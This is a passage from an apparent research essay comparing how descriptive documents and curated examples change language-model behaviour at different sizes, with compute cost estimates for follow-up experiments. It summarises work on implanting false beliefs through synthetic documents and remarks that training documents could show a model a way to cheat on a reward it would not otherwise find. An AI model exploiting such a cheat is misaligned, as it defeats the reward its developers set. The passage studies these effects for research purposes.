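Berglund and colleagues also tested whether the models could state what each chatbot does. Given enough data, even the smallest models could do this about as well as the largest, but they improved less at acting on the descriptions. This is what the explanation predicts.

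Part of the trend is unrelated to memory, because the smaller models were also worse at these tasks when the description was in the prompt. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) found a severe version of this problem in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Even when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the models failed to extract it 85% to 100% of the time, mostly because they ignored the passage. Putting the full charter in the prompt, as Baines and colleagues did at 27B, would help show whether the 4B model fails to recall the rules or to apply them.

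Another experiment by Berglund and colleagues is more encouraging for small models. They trained two copies of LLaMA 7B on the chatbot data but removed the descriptions of the German-speaking chatbot from one copy's data. Both then went through reinforcement learning on film reviews written in reply to an English prompt, with the reward

$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \times \text{German}(y).$$

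The first term is between 0 and 1, and the second adds 10 if the review $y$ is in German. After 500 steps, the copy trained on text about the chatbot wrote in German 88% of the time. The other copy never found the larger reward and only wrote more positive reviews. These results are averages over 50 combinations of random seeds.

The descriptions apparently made German just likely enough for reinforcement learning to find and strengthen it. The 4B model's result with 2% charter examples could have a similar cause. If so, testing a small model right after training on the documents will underestimate their effect. The same mechanism can do harm, since documents could also expose a model to a way to cheat that it would not have found by chance.

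Later work is mostly on larger models. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested a related ability, inferring a hidden fact from many separate training examples, and found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. It recommends a more careful study of scale. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), training GPT-4o on descriptions of a chatbot helped it pick up the chatbot's behaviour from later examples.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents for each of 24 false claims. A model trained on the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F used the false temperature when asked to write software for a smart oven. The trained models also kept to most of the false claims when another model argued with them, although claims that contradicted basic science held up less well. So descriptions can affect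 what a 70B model does in a practical task, but this gives no reason to expect the same from a model a tenth of the size.

### Curated answers from 125M to 175B

If small models struggle only with descriptions, then examples in the right format should work about equally well at every size. In an early study of curated text, *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned eight sizes of the base GPT-3 model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 80 questions with carefully written answers. Ten of the questions, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", covered subjects on which the models had done badly, and the rest covered history, science, technology and other broad topics. Each answer was between 40 and 340 words long, so together they had at most about 27,000 words.

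As a control, the researchers fine-tuned other copies on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, similar in length to the curated answers. Human raters scored how well each model's answers matched the intended values, without knowing which model had written them. Training on the curated answers improved these ratings and lowered toxicity more than training on the control passages did, so good prose alone does not explain the gain. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close equivalent in the training data.

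The effect was largest in the largest models, even though the training text showed the desired behaviour in exactly the format of the test. When Solaiman and Dennison had the models complete sentences about Muslims, the smaller fine-tuned models still produced words about terrorism, while the largest did not. Small models therefore seem to learn less from a small set of examples too, so the difference between showing the behaviour and describing it can't explain the whole effect of size.

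Two details limit the comparison. The largest base model was also the most toxic, so it had the most room to improve on that measure. Also, 80 examples is very few, and a small model may need more to learn the same thing. Solaiman and Dennison suggest this when they predict that larger models will need fewer examples.

### Tokens, learning rates and skill

The 4B model might have responded to more text. Baines and colleagues gave it at most 50 million tokens, compared with 190 million for the 27B model and a billion for GLM-4.5-Air. The 12B model gained 10 points from only 5 million tokens, but 50 million may still have been too few for the 4B model. The 1-million-token runs are almost uninformative at any model size because, even with an equal amount of replay text added, they lasted only about eight training steps of roughly 262,000 tokens each.

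Another possibility is that the learning rate was too low for the 4B model. Baines and colleagues used the same rate, 0.00001, for the document stage at every size. Small models usually tolerate and need higher rates, and Solaiman and Dennison used a rate ten times as high for their smallest model as for their largest. A higher rate at 4B might have produced an effect with the same documents, but probably with more forgetting, and smaller models already seem slightly more prone to forgetting.

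Differences in the amount of training text can also make model size look more important than it is. In the experiment with the invented Python 4 language, the larger models kept using more of the rules that fine-tuning had left out, but they had also trained on more documents. Baines and colleagues ran a second version in which each model trained on 40 million tokens.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 1,024 examples |
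|---|---|---|
| 12B | 39% | 8% |
| 31B | 49% | 26% |
| 110B | 41% | 11% |

With equal amounts of text, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, was little better than the smallest at using the omitted rules. With 200 million tokens, it used them 50% of the time after fine-tuning. Its parameter count is misleading because it uses only about 12 billion of its 110 billion parameters for any one token. A larger model is also not always more responsive, since the quarantine documents of O'Brien, Young and colleagues worked better at 120B than at 30B or 550B.

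Small models can look safe in agentic tests because they lack skill. That is a weaker explanation for the shipping result, because that task required a one-line answer and no tools.

The evidence favours a modest version of the original explanation. Small models seem to need more help than large ones before the text they are trained on changes their behaviour, and examples in the task's format provide some of that help. The 4B result doesn't establish a minimum size, because it comes from one model family, one fictional task and one learning rate.

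### What better experiments would cost

A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at 6 operations per parameter per token. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and computing the gradients takes about four more. For a billion tokens through a 1.7B model, that comes to

$$6 \times (1.7 \times 10^9) \times 10^9 \approx 10^{19} \text{ operations}.$$

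An H100 processor can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second at the precision normally used for training. At 40% utilisation, the run takes

$$\frac{10^{19}}{0.4 \times 10^{15}} \approx 25{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or roughly seven hours. By the same rule, the 20,000 hours that Tice and colleagues report for each 6.9B model imply about 32% utilisation, so 40% is a little optimistic but reasonable.

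Four of the five arms in the test described earlier need continued pretraining. At eight runs per arm, that is 32 runs. The table is based on a billion tokens per run and a price of $2 an hour.

| Model size | Hours per run | Cost per run | Cost of 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.6 | $1 | $36 |
| 1.7B | 7 | $14 | $450 |
| 4B | 17 | $33 | $1,070 |
| 8B | 33 | $67 | $2,130 |
| 70B | 292 | $583 | $18,700 |

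These figures leave out post-training, evaluation and failed runs. SFT would add little, since 100,000 conversations of 500 tokens each come to only 50 million tokens. An 8B model needs several processors at once to hold its weights and optimizer state, but total processor hours stay about the same. Writing the curated and matched texts would cost about $1,000 at $500 per billion tokens. That is more than the cost of all 32 runs at 1.7B, but every run and model size can use the same texts.

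Extending the 4B shipping experiment would be even cheaper. Training the 4B model on 190 million tokens of documents and an equal amount of replay, as was done with the 27B model, would take about six hours and cost $13. For about $600, a small team could repeat that run with eight seeds at each of three learning rates and train a control for every run.
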